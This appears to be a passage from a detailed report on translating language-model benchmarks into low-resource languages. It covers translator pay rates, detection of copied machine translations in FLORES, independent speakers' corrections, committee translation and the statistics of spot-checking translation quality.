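| 641 | 1.9 minutes | $15.19 |

The $8.75 hourly rate seems to be based on the project's schedule, not on recorded working hours. Translators had up to five days, and the smallest share was a fifth of the questions, or about 14,750 words. At $0.0237 a word, that share pays about $350, or $8.75 an hour over five eight-hour days. A translator who needed ten hours a day to finish would have earned $7 an hour.

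Most shares must have been larger than a fifth, because the team hired only 23 translators for eight languages, an average of about 25,600 words each. Translating that many words in 40 hours requires a speed of 641 words an hour, as in the last row of the table. The average translator therefore worked much faster than 369 words an hour, put in more than 40 hours, or both. Without a record of hours, nobody can tell whether the typical wage was nearer $15 or $5.

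Some features of the job made it easier to work fast. Winogrande contains pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says insects bother Matthew more than Donald because somebody "spent more time inside", and the second ends in "outside" instead. A translator who has finished the first needs to change only a word or two for the second, but gets the full rate for both. The University of Michigan's guide notes that some buyers pay less for repeated text.

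The team also let translators use machine translation if they checked the output and corrected any errors. This could save a lot of time in Amharic or Igbo, but less in a language that software translates badly. Because corrections took time and paid nothing extra, translators had a financial reason to accept output that looked good enough.

The work was also slow because both answer options had to fit the gap grammatically, while only one could make sense. A correct translation can easily break the grammatical requirement, as the Spanish word *pequeña* does in the suitcase example. A translator who spent 15 minutes rewording such a sentence would have earned about 47 cents for it.

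To discourage copying, a program warned the Upwork translators when more than 95% of the words in a translation matched a machine translation. In the finished Winogrande translations, at most 22% of the questions in any language exceeded that limit. In the medical questions from Translated, 79% did in Bambara. That share is surprisingly high for a language with so little digital text, and for work that cost the buyer about twice as much per word as the Upwork translations. However, a close match does not prove copying, because a short answer may have only one good translation.

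### One country's wage for eight languages

South Africa's average wage is a reasonable comparison for translators of Sepedi, Sesotho, Setswana and Tsonga, which are spoken there. It's much less useful for the other four languages, whose speakers live mainly in Ethiopia (Amharic), Mali (Bambara), Nigeria (Igbo) and Zimbabwe (Shona). A rate of $8.75 an hour may be good pay in a country with lower wages, but it would be very low for a Shona speaker who has moved to London.

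Even in South Africa, the comparison has weaknesses. The $7.30 figure comes from a 2020 report, so it was out of date by 2024. It's also an average for all kinds of work, whereas translation requires fluency in two languages. Freelancers pay for their own equipment and holidays and aren't paid for the time they spend looking for work, so the same hourly rate is worth less to a freelancer than to an employee.

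Local rates avoid some of these problems. Adelani and colleagues paid $549.78 for 1,020 pairs of XNLI sentences in South Africa and $355.86 for the same number in Nigeria, or about 54 and 35 cents a pair. The South African payment matches the average of $7.30 an hour if the work took 75 hours, or about 4.4 minutes a pair. It isn't clear whether the translators received the whole amount or the logistics company's fee came out of it.

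According to the University of Michigan's guide, some organisations try to pay one rate everywhere, while others adjust it to local pay and expectations. Under a single rate, people earn the same for the same work. Local rates may leave more money for other languages, but under them the Nigerian translators in this project earned about a third less than the South African translators for the same number of sentences.

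### The bill for one project

Alhanai and colleagues also published what each stage of the work cost:

| Work | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translating Winogrande | 23 freelancers | $15,126 |
| Correcting the translations | 28 freelancers | $9,179 |
| Rating the corrected translations | 48 freelancers | $4,681 |
| Translating three medical subjects from MMLU | Translated | $11,232 |

The two rounds of checking on Winogrande cost $13,860, or 92 cents for every dollar spent on translation. A team that budgets only for translation could therefore have only about half the money it needs.

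The true ratio of checking costs to translation costs may be lower, because the bills may not cover the same languages. The freelancers translated Winogrande into eight languages, but the team reports corrections and ratings for eleven. The other three are Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, which already had Winogrande translations. If the checking bills include them, checking cost about $1,260 per language and translation about $1,890, a ratio of two to three.

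The translation bill works out to 2.56 cents a word, slightly more than the 2.37 cents the team says it paid translators. Platform fees might explain the difference.

Translating the medical questions cost the buyer 5.2 cents a word if the bill covers only the eight main languages, or 4.8 cents if it also covers the virology questions that the team added in Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. This price was higher than the one on Upwork, but it also covered medical knowledge, recruitment and the company's own costs and profit, so it is unclear whether the translators earned more than the Upwork freelancers.

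These prices help explain why so many developers use software to translate. The medical questions average about 39 words. At five cents a word, translating 14,000 questions of that length would cost nearly $28,000 per language, or about $1.1 million for forty languages, not including checking. The whole of MMLU might cost less, since some of the medical questions are unusually long.

Alhanai and colleagues call human translation the most expensive part of their approach and a significant barrier to adding languages. They suggest that future projects use software to pick out the translations that most need checking. This would reduce the second and third costs in the table, but not the first.

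### Minimum, average and living wages

Projects justify what they pay translators by comparing it with a minimum, average or living wage. The minimum wage is the least that an employer may legally pay, and it often doesn't apply to freelancers. A country's average wage can be well above what most workers there earn if a few people earn a great deal. A living wage covers a decent standard of living in a particular place and is often higher than the legal minimum. Pay can meet one of these standards and miss another, so readers can judge a claim of "fair pay" only if the project names the standard and the amount.

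Projects differ widely in how much they disclose:

| Project | Paid workers | Description of pay | Amount given with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhanai and colleagues | Upwork translators | Above South Africa's average wage | $0.0237 a word |
| Adelani and colleagues | Professional translators | Appropriate, with rates that vary by country | $549.78 or $355.86 for 1,020 sentence pairs |
| Bayes and colleagues | Translators found through Masakhane | Above the local living wage | None |
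| Etori and colleagues | Giriama translator | In line with the local living wage | None |
| Thellmann and colleagues | Annotators who labelled cultural content | Individually agreed terms | None |

The last row comes from Thellmann and colleagues' 2026 comparison of translated and native tests. They recruited professional annotators through ProZ.com, a website for translators, to judge whether questions depended on culture, not to translate them. "Individually agreed terms" could mean a generous fee or a very low one, and two people may have received different amounts for the same work.

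A living wage is arguably a better standard than a national average, because it is based on what people need where they live. But Bayes and colleagues give no figure in their main text, so readers can't check whether the pay met that standard. Alhanai and colleagues disclose the amounts they paid, which makes their pay easier to criticise, but there is no evidence that they paid less than the others.

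Bayes and colleagues also say that they followed the Partnership on AI's guidelines for "data enrichment", the human work of preparing data for AI systems. The Partnership is a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups. In line with the guidelines, the team gave translators instructions, training materials and a clear way to get help, and paid them above the local living wage.

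Not all conference checklists cover pay. The reproducibility checklist in Alhanai and colleagues' paper, which appeared at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has questions on whether a new dataset will be public and why the researchers chose it. Its questions about datasets don't mention the people who made the datasets. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics has questions on whether authors have reported how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live, but it sets no minimum amount.

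Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend that papers about new datasets include evidence of fair pay. The most useful evidence would be the rate, the translators' countries and the hours they worked. Alhanai and colleagues give a rate but no hours, so their hourly figure is an estimate.

### Pay by the word or by the hour

A buyer who pays by the word knows the price in advance, but the translator earns less per hour if the text is hard. Hourly pay covers the translator's time even if a question takes half an hour, but the buyer doesn't know the final cost and has to trust the hours the translator reports.

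Paying by the word works better for ordinary text than for test questions. A long story problem may be easy to translate, while a four-word answer option may require the translator to research the correct medical term. Hourly pay covers the time for that research, but it also pays more for slow work.

A team could keep a predictable price per word and set it by timing a small batch first. If translators managed 200 words an hour and the team wanted them to earn $8.75 an hour, it would have to pay about 4.4 cents a word instead of 2.37. If they managed 600, about 1.5 cents would be enough. The rate would probably differ between languages, because software helps translators more in some than in others.

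Correcting a good machine translation, known as post-editing, is faster than translating from scratch, so buyers expect to pay less per word. Translated (2023) explains its policy with the example of Hanna, who translates 600 words an hour from English into Italian and earns €24, or 4 cents a word. If better software let her translate 900 words an hour, she would earn €36 at the old rate, but the company would lower the rate so that she earned €30. Each side would then get €6 of the €12 gain.

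Hanna's rate falls by a sixth, to about 3.3 cents a word. At that rate she needs to translate 720 words an hour, a fifth more than before, to earn her old €24 an hour, and she is better off only if she works faster than that. If the software didn't make her any faster, she would earn €20 an hour.

Translated bases its rates on the average time translators spend editing each word, which it has measured since 2011. The discount is reasonable where the software has improved. It would be unfair in a language where fixing the machine's draft takes as long as translating from scratch, unless someone had first measured editing speed in that language. Translated doesn't say in its explanation how the policy applies to languages such as Bambara, and nothing connects the example to the African medical translations the company sold.

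### Payment after review

Adelani and colleagues paid translators only after coordinators had reviewed the work and corrected poor translations. Etori and colleagues also paid after a quality check. Waiting to pay gives a project some protection, because it may struggle to get a translator to fix mistakes once it has paid in full.

The arrangement also shifts risk to the translator. Translation for *IrokoBench* took about two months, which is a long time to wait for payment. If a reviewer asks for changes, the extra work lowers the hourly rate unless the project pays for it. Someone who spent 75 hours on the South African XNLI sentences would earn $7.30 an hour, but 15 more hours of unpaid corrections would reduce that to about $6.10.

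Reviewers can be wrong, or may simply prefer another word. A translator could lose money over a matter of taste when a language has no agreed technical vocabulary. Paying in instalments would share the risk more evenly. The project could review and pay for the first hundred questions before the translator started on the rest. This would also reveal misunderstandings of the instructions before they affected the whole test.

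### Work without pay or credit

Some contributors are not paid. Between June and October 2024, Ousidhoum and colleagues surveyed people who work on languages with small or moderate amounts of data. The 81 responses covered more than 70 languages. Over 67% of respondents said at least one project had failed to give them proper credit. Credit could mean payment for a long annotation task or a part in writing the paper about a dataset they had helped build.

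Among respondents who had spent between a day and more than a month annotating data, 40% reported negative experiences of inadequate pay or recognition. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Others had heard that joining an online community to build datasets was prestigious and would look good on a CV.

The survey can't show how common such treatment is. Ousidhoum and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, mailing lists and direct emails, and they acknowledge that people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The respondents were also researchers and practitioners who had done many kinds of work, so the 67% is not an estimate of how many translators go unpaid.

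Many people have good reasons to volunteer. In the survey, 60% said they wanted to build technology for their own languages. But some projects took advantage of that wish by suggesting that the benefit to speakers was enough to justify unpaid work. Respondents described this in projects run by both small groups and large technology companies.

Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators properly, for example through legally binding contracts. They also recommend discussing authorship before the work starts and telling annotators which contributions would earn it, such as analysing errors in their language or choosing examples for the paper. Authorship can help a student's career but is of little use to a professional translator who doesn't publish research.

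### Whether higher pay improves translations

Higher pay could improve translations by attracting more experienced translators and by letting translators spend longer on each question without losing income. Both effects are plausible, but these projects' records can't confirm either, because none of the projects compared different rates for the same work.

Alhanai and colleagues paid the same rate per word in all eight languages, but the share of questions that the paid checkers changed ranged from 4.9% in Sesotho to 65.3% in Shona. Something other than the rate must explain most of that difference, perhaps the translators' skill or the checkers' strictness. A higher rate could still have improved the translations within each language if it had attracted better translators.

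The medical questions cost about twice as much per word to translate as Winogrande, but the comparison isn't fair because the medical questions were harder and a company handled their translation. The freelancers who rated the Winogrande translations also did not rate the medical ones.

A better test would assign translators at random to a higher or a lower rate, give them all the same questions to translate, and have reviewers judge the translations without knowing each translator's rate. If everyone had already agreed to take part, this would show whether pay changes how carefully people work. To learn whether higher pay attracts better translators, the team would have to advertise the two rates separately. Either experiment would need many translators in one language, because with only two or three at each rate, differences in individual skill could hide the effect of pay. It might be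 possible to find enough translators for Spanish or Swahili, but probably not for Tsonga.

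## How independent speakers check translations

A team that orders a test in forty languages can read few of the translations it gets back, so it has to ask other people to check them. The best-documented large-scale attempt at this was made for FLORES-101, a set of 3,001 English sentences that professional translators put into about a hundred languages. Researchers test translation software by using BLEU or chrF to compare its output with the professional translations. If a translator made a mistake, software that translated the sentence correctly may lose points.

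The sentences come from Wikinews, a travel guide and a collection of non-fiction for children. Belebele, the reading test in which the country Turkey was mistranslated as the bird, takes its passages from FLORES-200, the larger set that followed in 2022. Errors in the translated sentences can therefore also end up in a test of language models.

### The FLORES-101 procedure

Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*. Each language went through five steps:

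1. A language service provider translated all the sentences. Its translators had to be native speakers with at least two years' experience, and they could not use machine translation.
2. Other translators at the same company edited the result.
3. Software ran a series of automatic tests. If the translations failed any of them, the company had to translate again.
4. A reviewer at a different company read 20% of the sentences, about 600, and marked each error by type and severity. The reviewers for all the languages read the same sentences, which made the results easier to compare.
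5. The errors determined a score from 0 to 100. If it was below 90, the translations went back to the first company with the reviewer's report.

Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) included the reviewers' guidelines in an earlier version of the paper, published under the same title. The guidelines define major and minor errors much as MQM does, but also include critical errors, which distort the meaning so badly that the text is unfit for use. Mistranslation was the most common of the nine types of error. In one example, advice to prefer hand washing over sanitizer rubs became advice to wash hands with sanitizer rubs.

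The team chose its translation companies by trial. In each of eight language pairs, at least two companies translated the same 100 sentences, and another company judged the results. The team gave the work to the two best companies. A second trial tested whether a rejected translation should go to the other translation company or back to the one that produced it. Sending it to the other company would bring in a different translator, which matters most in languages where the first company may have only one. But the results hardly differed, so the team let each company fix its own work, which was simpler. In some languages, the same translator may therefore have made a mistake and corrected it.

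Because of the check, translators had to redo work in 45 languages, up to three times in some cases. Languages took 61 days on average. Goyal and colleagues left out several languages that still fell short of 90% after retranslation.

### Spotting copies of online translations

Four of the automatic tests checked for text in the wrong language, sentences that repeated the English, translations much longer or shorter than the English, and wording to which a language model assigned a low probability. The fifth compared the translations with the output of public translation engines and revealed the most significant problem: some translators were copying from these engines, although the instructions forbade it. Copies would make FLORES-101 unfair, because the engine they came from would score highly when compared with its own output.

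The team measured copying with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words and so also works in languages written without spaces. Let *x* be the translator's sentence, and let *A* and *B* be two engines' translations of the same English. The rule treats *x* as a copy of *A* if

spBLEU(*x*, *A*) > 50 and spBLEU(*x*, *A*) − spBLEU(*x*, *B*) > 20

If only one engine covers the language, only the first condition applies. The team set the cut-offs of 50 and 20 after studying how the scores were distributed in tens of languages.

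The second condition protects honest translators when a person and both engines all arrive at the same obvious translation. A sentence that closely resembles one engine's version and not the other's is more suspicious. These invented scores show how the rule works:

| Similarity to engine A | Similarity to engine B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40 | Copy of A |
| 85 | 75 | Not a copy |
| 45 | 10 | Not a copy |
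| 60 | B does not cover the language | Copy of A |

The company had to translate a language again if the rule flagged more than 10% of the sentences. Goyal and colleagues report that this reduced copying, but it can't have removed all of it, since up to 300 flagged sentences could remain in a language that passed. The rule also misses copies when the two engines produce similar translations, as in the second row, and it misses machine translations that a translator has edited until the similarity falls below 50.

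### What a score of 90% allows

All the languages in FLORES-101 scored at least 90%, and about half scored above 95%, but these scores are not the share of correct sentences. Goyal and colleagues report that in languages that passed, an average of 15% of the reviewed sentences had a major or critical error, and 2% had a critical one. In a sample of 600 sentences, that is about 90 that could mislead a reader, including 12 that are unfit for use.

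Neither version of the paper explains how the errors became a score. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) therefore had to devise their own formulas when they rechecked four languages. The first is based on sentences:

sentence score = (3 × correct + 2 × minor + 1 × major) / (3 × all sentences)

Here "minor" and "major" are the numbers of sentences with errors of that severity. A sentence with a critical error gets no points. The second formula is based on words:

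word score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / number of words

The choice of formula can decide whether a language passes. Suppose a language has the average FLORES-101 rates of critical errors (2% of sentences) and major errors (13%), but no minor errors, so the other 85% of its sentences are perfect. Its sentence score is 85% plus a third of 13%, or 89.3%, so it would fail. If each faulty sentence contains one error and the average sentence has 21 words, its word score is about 96%, so it would pass. Since about half the languages in FLORES-101 scored above 95%, the original formula was probably closer to the one based on words.

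### Four languages against the 90% standard

Taguchi and colleagues recruited one native speaker each for Japanese, Asante Twi (spoken in Ghana), South Azerbaijani (spoken mainly in Iran) and Jinghpaw (spoken mainly in northern Myanmar). They used FLORES+, the current version of FLORES-200, and followed the original definitions of errors. The sentences were so technical that the work took longer than expected, and the team stopped after the first 50. FLORES+ takes three or four sentences from each article, so those 50 cover only about 14 articles.

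| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Critical errors | Sentence score | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

All four languages fail on the sentence score, with less than 90%. On the word score, which is based on the same judgments, Asante Twi passes comfortably and the other three fail.

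Some of the errors are serious. In one news story, police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because officers had to balance the growing traffic against the right to protest. In the Jinghpaw translation, somebody tells people to move sideways and organise the houses blocking the road. In a Japanese translation, a politician who was "more style than substance" became one who looked better in photographs than in person.

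Other complaints are about conventions. The South Azerbaijani speaker marked spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences and reported a consistent problem with an invisible character that stops two letters from joining. Without it, a reader may mistake a vowel for an "h". But Taguchi and colleagues acknowledge that spelling varies in modern South Azerbaijani, so another speaker might have accepted many of these sentences. The Japanese speaker objected that the translations use the polite forms of conversation, although the original text was written news. This objection did not lower the score because the speaker did not mark any sentence as having the wrong register.

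The Japanese error counts include 25 cases of untranslated text, although only 16 sentences were not fully correct. Either some sentences were counted more than once or one of the numbers is wrong.

Some of the English text was almost impossible to translate well. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a pit stop in motor racing, and no native word for spring, because the region doesn't have four seasons. A translator can borrow a word or explain the idea, but a reviewer can reasonably dislike either. Even the Japanese speaker did not know the motor-racing term "co-driver".

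Taguchi and colleagues also trained a small translation model on Jinghpaw folktales and histories, dictionary examples and filtered web text. After this training, its BLEU score for translating Jinghpaw into English fell from 12.8 to 6.9 on FLORES+, but rose from 2.3 to 12.9 on other folktales and histories and from 17.4 to 23.4 on dialogues from a language textbook. A developer who looked only at FLORES+ would have thought that the training had made the model worse. Poor Jinghpaw in FLORES+ may have caused the drop. The score may also have fallen because folktales are poor preparation for translating news and travel advice, which would have lowered it even if the FLORES+ translations were perfect.

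### Corrections in four African languages

A year earlier, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had a larger group of volunteers check much more of the text for *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*. The volunteers, who were students and researchers in computing and linguistics, reviewed sentences in their native languages and rewrote the faulty ones. Most of them covered both public parts of FLORES, which contain 997 and 1,012 sentences.

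| Language | Sentences corrected in the first part | Sentences corrected in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Zulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |
| Xitsonga | Not reviewed | 8.2% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |

These percentages don't show whether the languages should have passed, because Abdulmumin and colleagues did not rate how serious the errors were or calculate a score on the 90% scale. A corrected sentence may have had a single misspelled word, or it may have meant something different from the English.

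The errors ranged from misspellings to mistranslations. The volunteers added one letter to the Northern Sotho *tswarelo* to make it *tshwarelo*. Another Northern Sotho sentence, about a baby called Nadia who was born by Caesarean section, implied that Nadia was the one having the operation. The Hausa version of a news story translated the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood as *Iyayen Tsararru*, "planned parents". In a story about a London protest, the Zulu translator rendered the street name Whitehall as a phrase about a white wall.

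The difference between the two Hausa parts is hard to explain, because a single company was supposed to have translated both. Different people at the company may have worked on each part. The volunteers may also have corrected small faults in the first part, such as plain letters in place of Hausa's special ones, but only bad sentences in the second. The size of the corrections fits the second explanation. In the corrected sentences, the number of edits was about 19% of the word count in the first part and 40% in the second.

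The volunteers suspected that software had produced much of the Hausa text. They compared it with new translations from Google Translate and found few exact matches, but several of the same wrong word choices. The shared errors suggest that software was used but don't prove it, because a person translating word for word can make the same mistakes. Google Translate may also have changed since the translators did their work, which could explain why there were few exact matches. If the volunteers are right, neither the ban nor the copy detector kept the software's translations out.

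Abdulmumin and colleagues also list problems that other users had reported publicly. The Cantonese sentences were Mandarin in traditional characters, and the text in four varieties of Arabic was nearly identical to Standard Arabic. For three of the four (Mesopotamian, Ta'izzi-Adeni and Najdi), this was because the translators had adapted the Standard Arabic version instead of starting from English. For sets made this way, reviewers read a tenth of the text and a list of terms, or in some cases only the list.

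Independent speakers make mistakes too. In their appendix, Abdulmumin and colleagues show how "I know them" is written in each of the four languages, but they swap the Northern Sotho and Xitsonga sentences.

### Failed checks or different standards

The later speakers read different sentences from the original reviewers, used other scoring methods or none, and had their own ideas of good writing. Their findings are therefore not enough to conclude that the original reviewers did a bad job.

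The original guidelines left plenty of room for such differences because they count "using a subpar word" as a type of mistranslation, and careful reviewers can easily disagree about which words are subpar. The Zulu translations, for example, had used "January", *uJanuwari* and *uMasingana* for the same month, and the volunteers chose *uMasingana* throughout. The consistency is an improvement, but a reviewer who saw only one of these sentences would have had no reason to object to *uJanuwari*.

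The procedure for FLORES-200 may have widened the gap between reviewers' judgments and those of outside speakers. Before the main work, translators and reviewers agreed on spelling, borrowed words and style, and every translator did a trial run of 200 sentences. Only 10 of the 73 languages that went through this procedure needed retranslation, compared with 45 in FLORES-101. The translations may have been better, but the reviewers had also agreed in advance to accept certain choices that a speaker outside those discussions might reject. Xitsonga, Asante Twi, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani all entered the collection with FLORES-200.

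Different standards can't explain the Jinghpaw result, though. Thirteen of the 50 sentences had critical errors (26%), compared with an average of 2% in the languages that passed the FLORES-101 check. Translating the police's request as a sentence about houses is an error by almost any standard. Copying from machine translation is an unlikely cause, since neither Google nor Microsoft offered translation into Jinghpaw in 2022. A shortage of qualified people seems more plausible. For some languages in FLORES-200, the organisers could not find reviewers who met their requirements, and accepted people without a degree if they had long commercial experience. It isn't known whether Jinghpaw was one of these languages.

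The original reviewers may also have done their job well but never seen the worst sentences, because they read only 20% of the text. If several translators had shared the work on a language, the reviewed sentences might have included little of the weakest translator's work.

A better comparison would have some of the original reviewers and some new speakers judge the same sentences, using the same instructions and formula. The organisers could mix in corrected versions without telling either group which were which. If both groups rejected the old version of a sentence and accepted the corrected one, the original check would have missed a real error. If only the new speakers rejected the old version, the two groups would more likely be applying different standards.

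### How other projects check test questions

A reviewer of a translated exam question also has to check that it still works as a question, and may miss a problem by reading it only as ordinary text.

After the paid checkers had corrected the African versions of Winogrande, Alhanai and colleagues had two freelancers rate each question as good, incorrect but understandable, or completely wrong. The freelancers rated the whole set, while the FLORES reviewers rated only a sample.

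In an average language, at least one of the two evaluators rated about 195 of the 3,674 questions (5.3%) completely wrong, and both gave that rating to about 7 (0.2%). The second figure is low mostly because the evaluators disagreed, so it doesn't show that serious errors are rare. If each had picked questions at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on about 3. They may have had different standards, or some may have clicked the wrong button. For most of the 195, it is unclear which evaluator was right.

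The other 94.7% include questions that an evaluator rated incorrect but understandable. Translations of that quality may be good enough for a chat but not for Winogrande. The rating scale also had no option for a question that gave away its answer, like the one with *pequeña*.

Alhanai and colleagues also asked the evaluators whether a typical native speaker might find each sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. About a fifth of all the questions were translated acceptably but failed this test because at least one evaluator did not consider the sentence typical. One of their English examples, about two people who disagree over whether "Sandstorm" is the greatest song ever written, would be no more familiar in a better translation.

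For *Uhura*, Bayes and colleagues also had their language coordinators settle disputes over wording. A coordinator can keep terms consistent across a whole test, which is difficult for freelancers who never talk to each other. But the coordinators also supervised the translators, so they were not strictly independent. Translators working in Amharic, Swahili and Zulu could also have software read their text aloud, which helped them notice unnatural sentences. Bayes and colleagues acknowledge that errors and inconsistencies may remain.

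Their translators and coordinators found faults that nobody would have noticed by comparing the translation with the English. One TruthfulQA question was "Is it true that Africa is the country with the most poverty?" Even an accurate Yoruba translation would repeat the mistake of calling Africa a country. The translators objected to both this mistake and the stereotype.

In other projects, the number of people checking each question ranges from several to none. BenchMAX, another multilingual test suite, assigned three annotators to each item, which makes it less likely that one person's habits will shape the whole test in a given language. In Global MMLU, most of the machine translations had no human review. Where people did edit them, their corrections were not an independent check of the finished version.

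The SMOL paper, which describes a set of professional translations used to train Gemini, acknowledges that the team did not check the translations for fluency because it had no trusted speakers outside the translation agency. Many projects in small languages probably have the same problem. Hiring a second company doesn't always solve it, since both companies may depend on the same few translators.

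### What survey researchers do differently

Researchers who run surveys in many countries have long faced a similar problem. If a question about trust in the police sounds slightly stronger in Polish than in Portuguese, a difference in the answers may come from the wording rather than people's opinions. Large projects such as the European Social Survey therefore translate by committee.

Two translators first work separately on the same questionnaire. They then meet a reviewer who knows both the language and survey design, and the group compares the two versions line by line. Someone with the authority to decide settles the remaining disagreements. A few ordinary speakers then try out the questionnaire, and the researchers ask them what they thought the questions meant. The team also records its decisions so that later users can see why it chose a word.

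With two separate versions, a reviewer who sees *uJanuwari* in one and *uMasingana* in the other has to choose between them, whereas a reviewer who sees only *uJanuwari* may accept it without thinking. The meeting also shows whether a disagreement is about an error or about taste, which is often unclear from the FLORES results.

Many survey researchers used to rely on back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language and the researchers compare the result with the original. It appeals to teams that can't read the target language, because they can do the comparison themselves. It would catch "leaves" translated as *se va*, which comes back as "goes away", but it would miss the error in *pequeña*, because that comes back as "small", which matches the original.

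Back-translation can make the worse of two translations look better, because a stiff, literal sentence like the one about the plant comes back almost unchanged, while a more natural one looks less faithful. A skilled back-translator may also work out the intended meaning of a garbled sentence and correct the error without mentioning it, so the researchers would approve the faulty Spanish because the English reads well.

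Full committee translation would be hard to afford for a large benchmark. A survey questionnaire may have a few hundred questions, while MMLU has about 14,000, and each would need two translations and a discussion. A team could still use the method for the instructions, recurring terms and a small set of difficult questions. One translator could then translate the rest, following the committee's recorded decisions.

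Trying out the questions is easier to copy. A team could ask fluent speakers who know the subject to answer the translated questions without seeing the English or the answer key. Hupkes and Bogoychev similarly had two people answer each newly written question for MultiLoKo. If a speaker picked a mammal when the key has the trout, the team would quickly find the missing "not". If speakers could fill the gap in a Winogrande sentence from its grammar alone, the team would know that the translation gave away the answer.

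## What a spot-check can and cannot show

Few teams can pay people to read every item of a translated test, so most judge the whole set from a sample. How much they learn depends on the sample's size, how they chose it, and how many of its errors the readers notice.

### When the sample looks clean

Suppose a Telugu speaker reads 50 randomly chosen items from a large test and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all the items is faulty, each random item has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, and the chance that *n* items are all sound is

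(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 10% of the test were faulty, 50 clean items in a row would have a chance of only 0.5%, so the team can practically rule that out. If 3% were faulty, the chance would be 22%, so it can't rule that out. The usual convention is to reject any *p* that gives the observed result a chance below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample:

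*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 items this is 5.8%. A shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three gives *p* as about 3/*n*, with no need for a calculator. To derive it, take natural logarithms, which turns the equation into *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05). The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* is about 3.

| Items read, all clean | Highest plausible error rate | Rule of three |
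|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A team that wants to promise an error rate below 1% has to read about 300 items in each language and find no errors.

Samples that contain errors are just as imprecise. Five faulty items out of 50 suggest an error rate of 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. For *PISA-Bench* (2025), a test built from questions in the international school assessment, native speakers read 50 of GPT-4's translations in each of five languages. They found errors in 12% of the French items and 24% of the Spanish ones. Fifty items were about 41% of the test, which makes the sample more informative than 50 items from a set of thousands. Even so, the share of faulty items in the full test could be from roughly 5% to 19% in French and 15% to 33% in Spanish.

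### Passing or failing a set

Sometimes a team only needs to decide whether to accept a translation. Factories have long made such decisions by acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a fixed number of items and rejects the batch if the number of faults exceeds a limit. *SEATauBench* (2026) applies this method to a test of customer-service agents, machine-translated into Indonesian, Thai, Filipino, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, native speakers had to read 90 or 91 randomly chosen pieces of text out of about 1,300 distinct ones.

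The limit *c* is the largest number of major errors for which

P(*X* ≤ *c*) = Σ C(*D*, *x*) × C(*N* − *D*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≤ 0.05

Here *N* is the number of texts, *n* the number read, *X* the number of major errors among those, and *D* is 5% of *N*, rounded up. C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the sum runs from *x* = 0 to *c*. If 5% of the 1,290 Thai texts had major errors, a sample of 90 would contain no major errors 0.8% of the time and exactly one 4.1% of the time. These add up to 4.9%, so the limit is one major error.

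This rule rarely accepts a bad set, but it often rejects a decent one. If only 2% of the Thai texts had major errors, a sample of 90 would still exceed the limit more than half the time.

All five languages passed, but the Indonesian result depended on what counts as an error. Reviewers had marked at least four texts in the required sample as major errors, enough to fail it. The team then accepted those four because the translated labels were intentional and the software converts them back into English before acting on them. That decision may well be right, but no sample size could have settled it. The team also pooled the required samples with extra texts, which raised the limits to between three and seven. It had chosen some of the extra texts to cover more kinds of material, so the 95% guarantee strictly applies only to the required samples.

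Checking items one at a time, and stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, usually takes less reading than checking a sample of fixed size. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) simulated both methods on existing labelled datasets. With strict settings, on a set of news texts with labelled names, the fixed sample needed 585 items and the one-at-a-time method needed 92 on average. The saving was smaller on a set of film reviews, from 682 items to 462.

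### Errors that the reader misses

All of these calculations assume that the reader catches every error. Let *s* be the share of faulty items that a reader catches and *f* the share of sound items that the reader wrongly marks. Then

observed error rate = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose 10% of the items in a test are faulty and a reader checks 600 at random. A reader who makes no mistakes would report about 10%, with a margin of about ±2.4 points. A reader who catches 60% of the errors and raises no false alarms would report about 6%, with a margin of ±1.9 points. That interval, 4.1% to 7.9%, excludes the true rate, and checking more items would only narrow it around the wrong value. If the second reader found no errors in 50 items, the true rate could still be as high as 9.7%, compared with 5.8% for the perfect reader.

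*MAPS* (2025), a test of agents in several languages, had people check 2,000 translated items, a quarter of the total. The paper calculates a margin of at most ±2.2 points and concludes that the check would almost certainly have caught any systematic translation error affecting more than about 2% of the items. An error that common would appear around 40 times in 2,000 random items. But the calculation is about whether a task was answerable, and a question can still be answerable when the translation drops a "not". The margin is also wider within each language, up to ±6.9 points for a language with 200 checked items.

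A team can measure *s* by planting errors. Someone puts an error into each of 50 sound translations, such as a dropped "not" or a changed number, and mixes them in with the items to be checked. If the reader finds 30 of the 50, *s* is about 60%, with an interval from 45% to 74%. An observed rate of 6% would then mean a true rate between 8% and 13%, before allowing for chance in the sample. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the true rate is higher still.

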